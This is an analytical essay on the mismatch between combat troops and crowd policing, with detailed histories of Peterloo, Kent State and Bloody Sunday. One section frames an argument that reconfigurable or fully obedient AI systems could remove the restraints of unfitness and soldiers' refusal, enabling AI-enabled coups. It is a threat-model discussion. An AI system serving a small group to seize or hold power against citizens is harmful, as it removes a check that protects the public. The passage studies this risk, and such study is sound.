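# Soldiers as police: why combat troops handle crowds badly, and whether AI removes that limit on using armed force at home

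## What makes soldiers and police different, and how the difference can restrain a government

Most countries keep soldiers to fight outside enemies and police to enforce the law at home. Governments still sometimes send soldiers into their own streets to break up a protest, put down a riot or patrol districts where the police have lost ground to criminals. When soldiers face a gathering, their job is crowd control, which means managing, containing or dispersing it. US military documents call this mission "civil disturbance operations". Some armies have military police who train for similar work, but governments often send combat troops, whose main training is to defeat an armed enemy. A few of those deployments have ended in notorious killings, such as the shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970.

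Some people conclude from that record that a government has a practical reason not to use its army against a crowd, even when the law allows it, if it knows the troops will do the job badly. This is an informal barrier, since it comes from the troops' poor fit for the work and not from law. The barrier may not last with artificial intelligence, because an armed machine may need only new software to take on a new role.

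### How the two jobs differ

*Citizens, Suspects, and Enemies* (Regan 2020), a study of American police who have come to treat some communities as adversaries, starts from a contrast that Donald and Kathleen Campbell published in 2010. Police protect and prevent, while soldiers overwhelm and pacify. Police see their surroundings as mostly benign and seldom use force, except as a last resort, whereas soldiers see theirs as mostly hostile and use force early and often. The Campbells meant these as ideal types, and many real officers and soldiers fall somewhere between them. Regan adds that police work inside a community and together with it, while an army faces outward and protects people without working alongside them.

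Police and soldiers differ most in how they may respond to a threat. Joseph Hope wrote in 2018 in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, that a police officer must first attempt an arrest and escalate only as necessary, while a combatant may strike first and resort to arrest if the situation calls for it. He gives the example of a woman held hostage by terrorists in her apartment. Police must try to keep her safe, but soldiers in a war could lawfully destroy the room with her in it, provided that the harm to civilians was not excessive compared with the military gain.

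Soldiers at war act under rules of engagement, orders that tell them when and against whom they may use force. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, summarizes the standing American rules. Senior officials may declare a group hostile, and soldiers may then attack its members regardless of what they are doing, unless those members are surrendering or too wounded or sick to fight. Soldiers may use force against anyone else only in response to a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, but they may respond with more force than they faced. They should try to calm the situation if time allows, but the rules do not require it.

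On American soil, troops who support the civil authorities work under stricter rules for the use of force, which require that force respond to a threat and be proportionate to it. Nevitt (2024) pointed out in *Deploying Soldiers on American Soil* that commanders cannot declare anyone hostile under these rules. The Oregon Military Department's *Response to Questions asked during the Informational Hearing* (2025) reproduces the card that the Army issued to Oregon troops mobilized by the federal government that autumn. The card allows soldiers to use any force only as a last resort, and then only the minimum necessary. They may not fire warning shots. They may not use deadly force to disperse a crowd, stop looting or enforce a curfew. Yet these rules share some vocabulary with the rules for war. Under both, a commander keeps the "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile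 act or demonstrated hostile intent. A soldier who learned those phrases on a base abroad therefore meets them again when facing a crowd at home, where they permit much less force.

International law makes a similar division. A 2013 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on a meeting of experts describes how three legal principles change between battle and law enforcement. In battle, the law presumes that attacking an enemy fighter is necessary, but in law enforcement, force must be absolutely necessary for a legitimate aim, such as self-defense or a lawful arrest. Proportionality in battle protects only the people and property around the target, whereas in law enforcement it also protects the suspect. Soldiers in battle must take care to spare civilians, while police must take care to avoid using force at all. Most of the experts thought that soldiers who enforce the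 law must follow the law enforcement rules.

Treaties account for part of the difference in weapons. According to Longuet's *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016), expanding bullets and riot control agents such as tear gas are the only weapons police use that the law of war expressly bans. Governments outlawed expanding bullets in war in 1899 because of the wounds they caused, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits riot control agents as a method of warfare. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, complained in 2003 that American troops were often allowed to shoot a man dead but not to use a nonlethal gas on him. Longuet defends the ban on tear gas because people in combat are more likely to breathe a lethal dose, and because its use on a battlefield can lead to the use of more toxic chemicals. The convention bans tear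 gas only in warfare, so troops on police duty at home may carry it, though they need the supplies and training to use it.

Ammunition is a less obvious problem. Soldiers usually fire full metal jacket rounds, which can go through one person and into another, as Hope explained. American police departments have for decades used hollow-point rounds, which should stay in the body of the person they hit. Soldiers who bring their ordinary ammunition into a city therefore put bystanders at greater risk, even if they all shoot only when the rules allow.

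Soldiers and police also cover their teammates differently. Infantry learn to move while their comrades fire, whereas police partners mostly cover each other by aiming and waiting. This difference became dangerous in Los Angeles in 1992, when Marines took a policeman's "cover me" as a call to start shooting.

### Skill, equipment and outlook

These differences fall into three kinds of mismatch between combat troops and police work: skill, equipment and outlook. Skill means practice in tasks such as making arrests, holding a line with shields, calming angry people, judging force by the stricter rules and working with police partners. Equipment mainly concerns whether they have less-lethal weapons (batons, shields, tear gas, pepper spray, Tasers and blunt projectiles, meant to stop people without killing them) or only rifles. Outlook is whether they see the people in front of them as fellow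 citizens with rights or as a population with enemies hiding in it.

An army can issue shields in an afternoon to soldiers who have never held one, and a soldier can master baton drills while still seeing the crowd as the enemy. But equipment, training and attitude also affect each other. Regan, writing about police who adopt military gear and habits, suggested that having the gear may make officers more likely to use it, and that an adversarial attitude makes the gear seem normal.

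Training and experience vary among both soldiers and police. Nevitt noted that a few military units specialize in law enforcement, though most have little training for it. Some part-time soldiers also have civilian jobs in law enforcement. Of 142 answers that the Oregon Military Department collected about its mobilized troops' occupations, 20 named such work. Good Authority's *Maybe U.S. police aren’t militarized enough* cites figures from the campaign group Campaign Zero, which put American police training at 58 hours on firearms and eight on de-escalation. The article contrasts this with soldiers, who rehearse de-escalation repeatedly throughout their careers.

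### Peterloo and the police of 1829

Britain's separation of soldiers and police owes something to the Peterloo Massacre. On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered on St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand the reform of Parliament. The National Archives' *The Peterloo Massacre* describes them as orderly. The magistrates wanted to arrest the main speaker, Henry Hunt. William Jolliffe, a lieutenant in the 15th Hussars, a regular cavalry regiment, wrote that the magistrates ordered constables to seize the speakers and sent a troop of Yeomanry, local volunteer horsemen, to support them at a walk (Peterloo 1819, 2019). The horsemen rode into a packed crowd that closed around them, and the Hussars had to go in to get them out. One officer boasted that the cavalry "rode at" the crowd "& leathered them properly". About eighteen people died and at least 400 were injured.

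Jolliffe's account favours his own regiment, because it presents the Hussars' charge as a rescue. Historians also disagree about the event as a whole. *Peterloo* (Poole, 2021) rejects both conservative accounts of an unintended "incident" and rival accounts of an early battle in a class war. Still, if Jolliffe was right about the walk into the crowd, the first mistake came from a lack of skill, and the Yeomanry's sabres and well-known dislike of radicals then made it far worse. Professional soldiers had done better in 1817, when the King's Dragoon Guards cleared a political meeting from St Peter's Field without injuring anyone.

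Ten years after Peterloo, the home secretary, Robert Peel, took a bill through Parliament that created London's Metropolitan Police, a full-time professional force under the Home Secretary. UK Parliament's history of the bill stresses rising crime and the need for patrols to prevent it, and Peterloo was not the main reason. But the memory of troops in the streets did shape how the new police looked. Peel knew how much the public mistrusted soldiers who put down riots and wanted his men to look civil, according to the GMP Museum's *The history of police uniform in Manchester up until WW2*. They wore top hats and blue tailcoats, and each carried a truncheon and a rattle. Some radicals still feared a militarized police state like Napoleon's France, according to New Histories' *Crime & Punishment* (2011). In 1842 the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, were still calling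 the police unconstitutional in their petition to the Commons. But the force faced hostile crowds from the beginning and learned by experience how to handle them without killing people, which gave governments an alternative they preferred to the army.

### Two American laws

Americans distrusted soldiers as police even before independence. In 1770, British troops fired into a Boston crowd and killed five people. John Adams, later the second president, blamed the use of soldiers to enforce civil law. Boston University's *Militarization of Policing Risks Turning US Cities into Battlespaces* quotes his description of soldiers as "wretched conservators of the peace".

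Congress wrote this distrust into criminal law in 1878 with the Posse Comitatus Act (the Latin name refers to the citizens a sheriff could call on for help). The act makes it a crime to use the Army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Congress added the Air Force in 1956. Nevitt counted about twenty exceptions in Pentagon regulations besides the best-known one, the Insurrection Act.

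Under the Insurrection Act, the president may send federal troops to enforce the law inside the country. Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, called it a vague and rarely used law that gives the president broad power, though "not a blank check". Nevitt wrote that even when a president invokes the act, the troops support civilian police and do not replace them.

The National Guard consists of part-time state troops whom the president can place under federal command. *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) describes three legal statuses in which they serve. On state active duty, they answer to their governor. Under Title 32 of the US Code, the governor still commands them, but the federal government pays them and sets the mission. Under Title 10, they are legally the same as full-time federal soldiers, and the Posse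 Comitatus Act binds them only in this status.

### The argument that AI removes the barrier

The argument about AI has four steps and is relevant to AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize or keep power.

1. **Combat troops police badly.** They lack the skill, the equipment or the outlook for crowds and street patrols, and so cause harm that trained police would avoid.
2. **Leaders know this and hold back because of it.** They expect a fiasco, and the expectation keeps troops off the streets on occasions when leaders would otherwise have sent them.
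3. **Engineers can refit AI systems quickly.** They can change a machine's role by altering its instructions, settings, software modules or payload, without building a new machine. This is reconfiguration. They can also further train an existing AI model on new examples, which is fine-tuning.
4. **So the restraint disappears.** A government with such machines no longer has to choose between a force that is bad at the job and no force at all.

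Evidence for the claim about leaders is the hardest to interpret, because people who decline to use troops usually have several reasons. When Congress wanted the armed forces to fight the drug trade in 1988, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci testified that they "should not become a police force". Nevitt reports that Carlucci doubted the military's competence for the work and also worried about diverting resources from other missions. In 2020 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed a draft order invoking the Insurrection Act against protesters. His public reasons concerned the Constitution and an apolitical military. The Pentagon judges civil authorities' requests for help by six criteria (legality, lethality, risk, cost, appropriateness and readiness), none of which explicitly covers whether the troops know how to do the task.

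Carlucci and Milley gave advice, but the decision to use troops belongs to the president. An officer's distaste for police work restrains a government only if it influences the person who gives the order or changes what happens afterwards.

The last step is an inference, and it holds only where a government kept troops off the streets because they were poorly suited to crowd control. If the reason was a statute or a fear that soldiers would disobey, better machines for crowd control would not by themselves change its decision.

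### Unfitness, law and refusal

Three restraints can keep an army out of the streets, and writers often treat them as one. The first is unfitness, an informal barrier that exists because the troops would do the job badly. The second is law, which prohibits using troops no matter who they are or how well they might do the job. The third is refusal, when soldiers decline to carry out the order. The American founders relied on the hope of refusal when they preferred militias to a standing army. Alexander Hamilton, whom Regan quotes, saw no danger in men "daily mingling with the rest of their countrymen" and sharing their feelings. On this view, even militiamen who might have been hopeless at crowd control would have been safe, because they would not turn their weapons on their neighbors.

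Different things weaken each restraint. Training and equipment make soldiers better at policing but don't change the law. A president can lift a legal bar by invoking the Insurrection Act, but that doesn't make soldiers better at handling crowds. A machine that obeyed every order would remove the possibility of refusal even if it handled crowds badly, so an argument about obedient machines is separate from an argument about adaptable ones.

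The law alone can bar soldiers from policing a crowd, even when they are able and willing to do it. Suppose a National Guard company of military police comes from Arkansas, where, according to Nevitt, Guard members have broad powers of arrest. The soldiers have trained for crowds, have shields and batons, and are willing to go. While the governor commands them, they may arrest people in a riot in Little Rock. If the president then takes the company into federal service under Title 10, the Posse Comitatus Act applies, and the same soldiers may no longer make those arrests unless the president invokes the Insurrection Act or finds another exception.

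## Kent State, 1970

The Ohio National Guard could legally be sent to Kent State University in May 1970 because the state constitution let the governor call out the Guard to enforce the law. The troops answered to him, not to the president, and they did not refuse to go. The main question in this case is therefore how well they were suited to the work.

### Why the Guard was there

On 30 April President Richard Nixon announced that American troops had entered Cambodia, widening a war that many people thought was winding down. The next night students and others in the town of Kent broke shop windows, lit a fire in the main street and threw rocks at cars. On the evening of 2 May, as the first guardsmen arrived, students burned down the building that housed the university's program for training military officers.

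Accounts differ on who wanted the troops. In *When There is Tumult*, an Army captain's master's thesis on the Ohio Guard's riot duty, Herbert (1982) wrote that the mayor and university officials agreed to ask for them after considerable deliberation. The historian Brian VanDeMark wrote in an essay for the Mississippi Free Press that Governor James Rhodes sent them against the advice of the university and many local officials, and that the county prosecutor had warned Rhodes people might die. Rhodes was trailing in the US Senate primary due on 5 May and had promised to meet campus violence quickly with force. Herbert thought Rhodes would probably have done the same without an election, because early deployment had been his policy for years.

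The detachment came to Kent exhausted from duty in a violent truckers' strike, according to Surbrug (2021), in *Report of the President's Commission on Campus Unrest*. About 4,000 Ohio guardsmen had gone out on 29 April to guard truck terminals, escort convoys and watch highway overpasses. The President's Commission on Campus Unrest found in *On the Kent State Tragedy* (1970) that the three units that faced the students on Monday 4 May had slept an average of three hours the night before. The captain of Company A said none of his men got to bed before nine that morning, and their officers woke them at about 11:30 to go back on duty.

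Most of the men carried the M1, a Second World War rifle that could kill at 1,000 yards. They also had bayonets, tear gas and gas masks. Ohio's 1969 plan for civil disturbances instructed them to carry their rifles "with a round in the chamber" and the safety on. Under Army doctrine, soldiers loaded only on an explicit order and in the face of evident danger. At Kent State a guardsman had only to flick a switch near the trigger before he could fire, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Commission Asks Ban on Live Ammo* (1970). The Ohio plan also allowed shooting to break up rioters who had heard the Riot Act, if other reasonable means failed. In 2025, Oregon's guardsmen carried a card that forbade shooting for this purpose.

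Accounts of their riot training conflict. VanDeMark wrote that the guardsmen had no training in calming people down or in using as little force as possible. Herbert found that the Army had required 33 hours of civil disturbance instruction a year since early 1968, including an hour on minimum force, and that Ohio officers had to read their men an instruction to use only the force they needed. VanDeMark's claim may be too strong, though an hour in a classroom is not much. More tellingly, the Army had dropped eight hours of practice in the squad and platoon formations that the Ohio Guard would need on 4 May, then restored two of them. Its planners had come to expect riots like the one in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965, with scattered looters and snipers.

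### The march and the shooting

Shortly before noon, about a hundred guardsmen stood near the burnt building, facing students across the Commons, a stretch of open grass. The university had banned rallies, although the Justice Department later judged this one legal. Brigadier General Robert Canterbury, the Ohio Guard's assistant adjutant general, had a campus policeman drive along the edge of the crowd in a jeep and use a bullhorn to order people to leave. Nobody left, and more students arrived as classes ended. Estimates of the whole crowd, including onlookers, range from under 2,000 to 3,000.

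Canterbury then sent about 75 men forward in a line behind a barrage of tear gas. The students retreated over a rise called Blanket Hill, throwing stones and jeering. Company C went to block the far side of Taylor Hall, while Company A and Troop G followed the crowd down to a practice field, where the students nearly surrounded them. Some guardsmen knelt and aimed their rifles but did not fire. After several minutes, the two units started back up the hill.

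A group of 20 to 50 students followed the guardsmen, and perhaps half threw stones at some point. Stones hit one of the senior officers, Fassinger, six times. At about 12:25, near the top of the hill, guardsmen turned and fired.

Twenty-eight guardsmen later admitted shooting. The President's Commission on Campus Unrest counted 55 rifle rounds from 25 of them, five pistol rounds from two and one shotgun round from another, a total of 61 shots in about 13 seconds. They killed four students and wounded nine. The National Park Service (2021) gives the same duration and casualties but 67 shots. The commission based its count on what guardsmen acknowledged and wrote elsewhere of "at least 61", so 61 is best read as a minimum.

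Canterbury testified that the nearest students were within four or five yards, but photographs show at least 20 yards of open ground in the direction of fire. The closest student the guardsmen hit was 20 yards away, the closest they killed was at least 85 yards away, and the farthest they wounded was about 250 yards away. They shot only two of the thirteen students they hit from the front. One of the dead, Sandra Scheuer, was probably walking to a class, and another, William Schroeder, was training to be a military officer.

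Fire discipline means that soldiers shoot only on orders or under their rules, and stop when told to. It failed on the hill, at least at the start. Three officers, Canterbury, Fassinger and Major Jones, said that nobody had ordered the men to fire, and all three tried to stop them. Jones shoved rifle barrels upward and hit men on their helmets with his stick.

### What the Scranton Commission concluded

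Nixon gave the inquiry to a commission led by William Scranton, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania, and often called the Scranton Commission. Its staff interviewed hundreds of witnesses and studied 8,000 pages of FBI reports. In October 1970 it condemned the violence of some students and called the shooting "unnecessary, unwarranted and inexcusable" (quoted in the US National Archives' *Campus Scene, Kent State University (OH)*). It found no sniper and no danger that called for lethal force.

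The commissioners called Canterbury's decision to disperse the noon rally, which was peaceful at the outset, "a serious error". They also wrote that guardsmen facing student demonstrators must never again receive loaded rifles "as a matter of course". They opposed the general issue of loaded weapons to anyone controlling a disorder, except against armed resistance. Surbrug pointed out that Nixon's written reply focused on youth culture and the generation gap and practically ignored this advice.

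### The order to fire

The commission knew that a few students and a few guardsmen claimed to have heard something like an order, but it concluded that nobody had given one, by word or gesture. Half a century later, VanDeMark (2024) found evidence against that conclusion. *Kent State* opens with a man who for years didn't tell even his wife the whole truth, at first because of the legal danger. VanDeMark's main new witness, Matthew McManus, a platoon sergeant on the hill, said he had shouted "Fire in the air!" as protesters came near.

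McManus wanted the men to shoot over the students' heads. VanDeMark argues that some of them, in gas masks and amid the noise, heard or reacted to only the first word of his order. Marines in Los Angeles misunderstood "cover me" in a similar way. Warning shots were against Guard regulations, the men had no training in firing them, and McManus had no authority to give such an order with officers close by.

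This account is uncertain. McManus had earlier said he gave the order only after the shooting began, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *Kent State*, though the review also notes that VanDeMark fits the new version to witness testimony. Ideastream Public Media (2024) says only that the order may have contributed. Jones remembered an explosion like a firecracker and then two rifle shots before the volley, and Canterbury thought the first shot came from a distance and not from a military weapon. McManus's shout could have led one or two men to fire before the rest, but it does not explain everything the officers said they heard.

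The guardsmen had reason to fear prosecution, so their accounts also need careful reading. According to The New York Review of Books, *The Washington Post* reported in October 1970 on the charge that the Guard had fabricated its excuse for firing. A federal grand jury later indicted eight guardsmen, but none was convicted.

If McManus told VanDeMark the truth, the shooting happened more because the unit was frightened and nobody had taught it to use a warning than because the soldiers saw the students as enemies. Most of the 61 rounds hit no one, which suggests that many of the men were not aiming at people.

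### The Ohio Guard's record before Kent State

Herbert's thesis is the strongest evidence against the view that these troops were simply unfit for the work. He counted 36 times that the governor called out the Ohio Army National Guard between 1965 and 1970. He found that when troops went onto the streets, they almost always stopped the disorder without killing anyone and with very few injuries. He called Kent State an "aberration" and blamed poor leadership by Guard and civilian officials.

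The record owed much to preparation. After Watts, Ohio's officers studied what the California Guard had done there, assigned liaison officers to city police departments and wrote plans for each city. In Dayton in 1966, Colonel James Clem visited each contingent before it went out, told the men to keep their chambers empty, paired them with police and rotated them so they could rest. The city was fairly calm within a day. In Detroit in 1967, by contrast, Michigan guardsmen with very little riot training fired, in Herbert's words, at "snipers, street lights, shadows and each other".

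*The Rock and The Hard Place* (Johnson, 1974), an essay by an Army lawyer, reports a similar claim by the Guard's own association that in the 28 months before Kent State, the only civilian death chargeable to the Guard anywhere in the country was that of an armed robber. The association lobbies for the Guard, and much of Herbert's evidence comes from the Ohio Guard's files and from interviews with its retired and serving officers, so neither source is neutral. Still, Herbert was willing to fault the Guard and reported its worst incidents in detail.

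However, the figure of 36 is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes six prison disturbances and ten occasions when troops assembled but never went out. Herbert counted fifteen incidents in which troops took an active part, and he judged that their arrival brought the disorder under control in eleven. Most of these were city riots, in which small groups roamed the streets and tended to avoid soldiers. Troops dealt with them by closing off an area, patrolling it with the police and guarding firemen.

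A thousand students on a lawn are a different problem, because troops have nowhere in particular to drive them, many of them are doing nothing illegal, and in 1970 few had learned to fear soldiers. Herbert himself noted that the Ohio Guard had not used massed formations against a crowd since the labor disputes of the 1930s. It did so again on 30 April 1970, at Ohio State University in Columbus. Its recent experience with the task that went wrong at Kent State was therefore essentially this one success, four days earlier.

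### Unfit troops or bad command?

Ohio State is still the best comparison available, because the same state Guard faced angry students there in the same week, under the same plan. It used about 500 men, supported by police, against roughly as many students as Canterbury faced at Kent State with 75. University officials ordered the dispersal and read the Riot Act first. The troops needed three sweeps to clear the grass, and the tear gas probably did more than the bayonets, but nobody was seriously injured. Afterwards the university allowed rallies on the lawn. Clem, who took over command there on 2 May, told officials that he would not use troops to break up crowds in places where the crowds could do no damage.

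Canterbury acted on his own judgment, with no police or other troops ready to support him. He pushed a crowd he could not hope to disperse, until his men stood in the open and had to retreat in front of it. Herbert thought this departed radically from what the Ohio Guard had learned in five years.

Comparing the same soldiers under different commanders would help separate the two explanations, and Herbert's account offers something close to that comparison. Troop G, which did much of the shooting at Kent State, belonged to the 2nd Squadron of the 107th Armored Cavalry. Two years earlier that squadron had patrolled Youngstown, Ohio, during the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King. The guardsmen carried loaded rifles and had machine guns mounted on jeeps, but they never fired. Some of the men would have been replaced by 1970, and in Youngstown they faced looters rather than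 a massed crowd, but the comparison counts against the idea that such soldiers will shoot whenever a riot frightens them.

No case directly shows whether 75 tired military police, trained for crowds but carrying loaded rifles, would also have fired if they had carried out Canterbury's plan. The conduct of American police at the time suggests that a police background did not guarantee restraint. Before the Guard reached Ohio State, police there had already shot seven people with shotguns. Ten days after Kent State, police in Mississippi fired more than 60 rounds into a dormitory at Jackson State, a mostly Black university, and killed two students.

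Canterbury had also commanded the Guard in Cleveland's Hough district in 1966, when guardsmen at a roadblock fired on a car that seemed to be driving off. They severely wounded a woman and her seven-year-old son, and hit a baby. Someone had shouted to stop the car and shoot at it, but nobody established who. The incident clearly resembles McManus's account. A weak commander can explain both incidents, but so can soldiers who took a shout to shoot as reason enough to fire. Herbert stressed that some 2,200 guardsmen served in Hough and that the rest showed restraint.

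The evidence suggests that bad command was the main reason the guardsmen were in a position to kill anyone. But bad command can itself reflect soldiers' poor fitness for handling crowds, because generals are soldiers too. A commander who knew crowds well would have left a peaceful rally alone, or at least brought enough men. Still, much of the fault was Canterbury's own, since he had riot experience and Ohio had sound doctrine on troop numbers and on working with the police.

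The policy of carrying loaded rifles came from the state's headquarters, and Herbert traced it to Watts, where California's guardsmen had met gunfire. Guard officers, whom he described as essentially combat officers, responded by arming every man to protect himself. Herbert listed the policy among the three main causes of the deaths, along with the general's misjudgment and the indecision of civilian officials, and thought the men would probably not have fired if they had first needed an order to load. Here the outlook of combat troops did harm, though less through the young men on the hill than through the officers who wrote their instructions. Officials could correct that failing with a sentence in a plan, without turning soldiers into policemen.

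### What changed afterwards

If the prospect of a fiasco keeps governments from using troops, Kent State should have made officials more reluctant to call them in. The evidence from the following weeks is mixed. On 6 May Rhodes reversed himself and advised the state universities to close. After trouble at Ohio University in mid-May, its officials closed the campus rather than risk violence, and 2,000 guardsmen only provided security while the students packed. But after a small group rioted near Ohio State on 21 May, university and city officials called for the Guard again, and six battalions came.

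Herbert wrote in 1982 that Ohio had not called out its Guard against a civil disturbance since August 1970. An informal barrier could explain this, but so could the end of the large protests, and the record is not enough to separate the two. Elsewhere, the Guard still carried out 81 disturbance operations between 1971 and March 1974. Earlier failures had not deterred officials either. According to *Training and Equipping the Army National Guard for Maintaining Order*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, the Guard went out 260 times between January 1965 and October 1971, compared with 88 times in the previous twenty years. After Detroit, civilian officials had become more willing to call for troops early, and the Army had responded to the Guard's poor performance with more training.

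After the Kent State shootings, the National Guard Bureau, the federal office that oversees the Guard, convened a study group in November 1970 to compare the states' plans with the Army's. According to Johnson, provisions such as Ohio's for carrying a round in the chamber came under "agonizing reappraisal", and every state eventually accepted the Army's limits on deadly force. Under a typical new plan, soldiers could not shoot to stop looting or enforce a curfew. They could use deadly force only if lesser force was unavailable or had failed and shooting did not increase the danger to bystanders. Even then, it had to be necessary to prevent death, serious injury or the destruction of something like a public water supply, or to stop people who had committed such acts from escaping.

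Recruits now received 15 hours of civil disturbance training during or after basic training. Units with a riot mission had to hold eight hours of leadership training a year, plus refresher courses. A federal appeals court ruled that judges could supervise how the states trained and used the Guard, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling, which left the remedy to the Army and the states.

Ohio asked for special riot equipment in October 1970, though its adjutant general later said he had started the study behind the request well before the shootings. In 1972 the state's Guard received 500 shotguns, 5,000 pairs of handcuffs, 7,000 pieces of body armor, floodlights, loudspeakers, cameras and sniper rifles with better sights. The equipment was meant to protect soldiers better and arm them with something less lethal than an M1. Ten years later the Guard had never used it.

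The new rules did not remove the mismatch between combat training and crowd control. VanDeMark wrote in 2025, the year the Guard received an order to form crowd-control units, that its equipment and training had improved a great deal but that most guardsmen still prepared mainly to fight wars. Johnson had already found in 1974 that young soldiers accepted the idea of minimum force more easily than older officers and sergeants, some of whom would be in charge during operations. Only 17 states seemed to be running a full program of exercises. Nobody had filed a claim or a charge over the 81 operations since 1971, and most states were satisfied with their training. But Johnson had also heard informally that guardsmen went out on one of those operations with rounds in the chamber.

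## Bloody Sunday, 1972, and the retraining of the British Army in Northern Ireland

Full-time soldiers have also killed people while policing crowds, so the guardsmen's part-time service may not explain the deaths at Kent State. On 30 January 1972, less than two years after Kent State, full-time paratroopers sent to arrest rioters in Derry (officially Londonderry), Northern Ireland's second city, shot thirteen people dead on what became known as Bloody Sunday. The British Army stayed in Northern Ireland for another 35 years and retrained its soldiers for the work, so the case is also a test of whether training can make combat troops behave more like police.

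### Why the Army sent paratroopers

British soldiers went into Derry on 14 August 1969 to restore order after violent clashes between residents and the police. The law allowed this. Many nationalists, the mostly Catholic people who wanted a united Ireland, saw the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), Northern Ireland's police force, as the servant of a Protestant government, so at first the soldiers had an advantage over the police. According to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1982), the RUC was responsible for five deaths in the last five months of 1969 and the Army for two.

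The advantage did not last. *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* (Saville, Hoyt and Toohey, 2010), from a twelve-year public inquiry by a British law lord and two judges from Canada and Australia, found that nationalists in Derry had largely turned against the soldiers by January 1972. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule, dominated a large "no go" area that even the Army entered only in force. The Northern Ireland government had banned marches and begun internment, the imprisonment of suspected terrorists without trial. Civil rights campaigners decided to march against internment despite the ban.

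Frank Lagan, the senior police officer in the city, advised letting the march go ahead. The authorities decided instead to let people march through the nationalist districts but to block the roads to the city centre with barriers. Because the police could not control a crowd that size, soldiers would man the barriers. The judges thought this plan reasonable.

Major General Robert Ford, who commanded land forces in Northern Ireland, visited Derry in early January and disliked the attitude of Lagan and the local Army commanders. He wrote to his superior that the Army was "virtually incapable" of dealing with the city's young rioters. He was coming to think that the minimum force required was to shoot selected ringleaders after clear warnings. The judges were surprised that such a senior officer could seriously consider this, but were sure that nobody adopted the idea. Ford ordered an extra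 battalion to Derry to make arrests if the march ended in a riot, as everyone expected. He chose the 1st Battalion of the Parachute Regiment (1 PARA), based near Belfast.

The judges considered Ford's choice of 1 PARA open to criticism, because the battalion had a reputation for excessive physical violence and might inflame the city further. But they distinguished rough handling from unjustified shooting, which they held he had no reason to expect. His decision still counts against the idea that leaders keep unsuitable troops away from crowds. The battalion's reputation did not stop him from using it, and may even have appealed to him, since he thought the local approach was too soft.

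### Wilford's orders

The plan stated that 1 PARA would make arrests only on the orders of Brigadier Patrick MacLellan, who commanded the brigade in Derry. On the day, the organisers changed the route at the last moment to avoid the barriers, but part of the crowd carried on to the barrier in William Street and threw stones. The soldiers there, from another infantry battalion, the 2nd Royal Green Jackets, replied with rubber bullets and a water cannon. The judges found that they acted with restraint.

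Just after 3:55 p.m. Lieutenant Colonel Derek Wilford, commander of 1 PARA, suggested by radio that he send a company through that barrier to arrest rioters. MacLellan waited until he had grounds to believe that the rioters and the peaceful marchers had separated. At 4:07 he authorised one company to go in, but not to conduct a running battle down Rossville Street, which led into the nationalist Bogside district. This meant the soldiers were not to chase people down that street.

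Wilford sent that company through on foot. Without authority, he also sent Support Company in vehicles through a different barrier and down Rossville Street. The riot was dying down, and he had concluded that he would otherwise make few arrests, but he did not tell MacLellan. The judges thought he also wanted to show the local troops how to deal with rioters. He thought those troops had been sheltering behind barricades like "Aunt Sallies", the fairground dummies that people throw things at. He did not tell Major Edward Loden, who commanded Support Company, about the ban on chasing people.

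The operation had little chance of catching rioters. Support Company had not been able to see the stone-throwing, so its men could not tell a rioter from a marcher, and the people in front of them ran when the armoured vehicles arrived. The soldiers made only six arrests in the area where they got out. Wilford had also told his men that the Bogside was dangerous, and he knew that under fire their training would lead them to move forward and seek out what he called the "enemy" rather than withdraw. Infantry need that habit in battle, but it was dangerous in a street full of fleeing civilians.

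### Ten minutes in the Bogside

The first shooting came before MacLellan gave his order. Two paratroopers in a derelict building shot Damien Donaghey, who was 15, in the thigh, and fragments hit John Johnston, 55, a little way behind him. A member of the Official IRA, one of two rival IRA organisations, then fired at soldiers and hit a drainpipe. Johnston died that June. Many people in Derry count him as the fourteenth victim, but Saville and colleagues listed him among the injured.

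Soon after Support Company drove in, an officer the inquiry called Lieutenant N fired his rifle over the heads of people in an alley, some of whom were throwing stones. He said he had no other way to stop an attack. The judges rejected this and concluded that he probably wanted to frighten the crowd into moving. The city walls and high blocks of flats made gunfire echo, and some paratroopers who heard the shots thought that the IRA had opened fire or that a soldier was returning IRA fire. Lieutenant N's shots helped to start the killing, as shots fired in the air to scare people may have done at Kent State.

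Soldiers near the flats then killed Jackie Duddy, 17, as he ran away. Others fired down Rossville Street towards a rubble barricade and killed six people, including one who was running from them and another who was crawling. They also wounded a man who had gone to help his dying son. Four soldiers went into Glenfada Park North, a housing complex, out of sight of their officer. Within seconds they shot six people, killing Jim Wray and William McKinney. Both men had wounds in the back, and one soldier probably shot Wray a second time as he lay on the ground.

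One of the four, Private G, went into the next courtyard and killed two people with one bullet, which passed through Gerard McKinney and into 17-year-old Gerald Donaghey. A bullet that had hit William McKinney had probably also wounded a boy of 16. The soldiers were firing high-velocity army rifles, which are dangerous in a crowded street because a bullet can pass through one person and hit another. The last to die were Patrick Doherty, who was trying to crawl to safety, and Bernard McGuigan, who was waving a piece of cloth.

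Support Company fired more than 100 rounds in about ten minutes, and none of its men were shot. The soldiers gave no warning before they shot anyone, and none of the people they hit posed a threat of death or serious injury. The judges thought that Gerald Donaghey probably had nail bombs in his pockets but were sure that this was not why Private G fired.

The company that Wilford had sent in on foot also reached the Bogside, and none of its men fired a shot. They belonged to the same battalion as Support Company and had the same training and reputation, so those things alone cannot explain the killings. The comparison is imperfect, because Support Company, which Wilford had sent in against orders, got out of its vehicles on open ground beneath flats from which its men thought the IRA operated.

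### Panic or contempt

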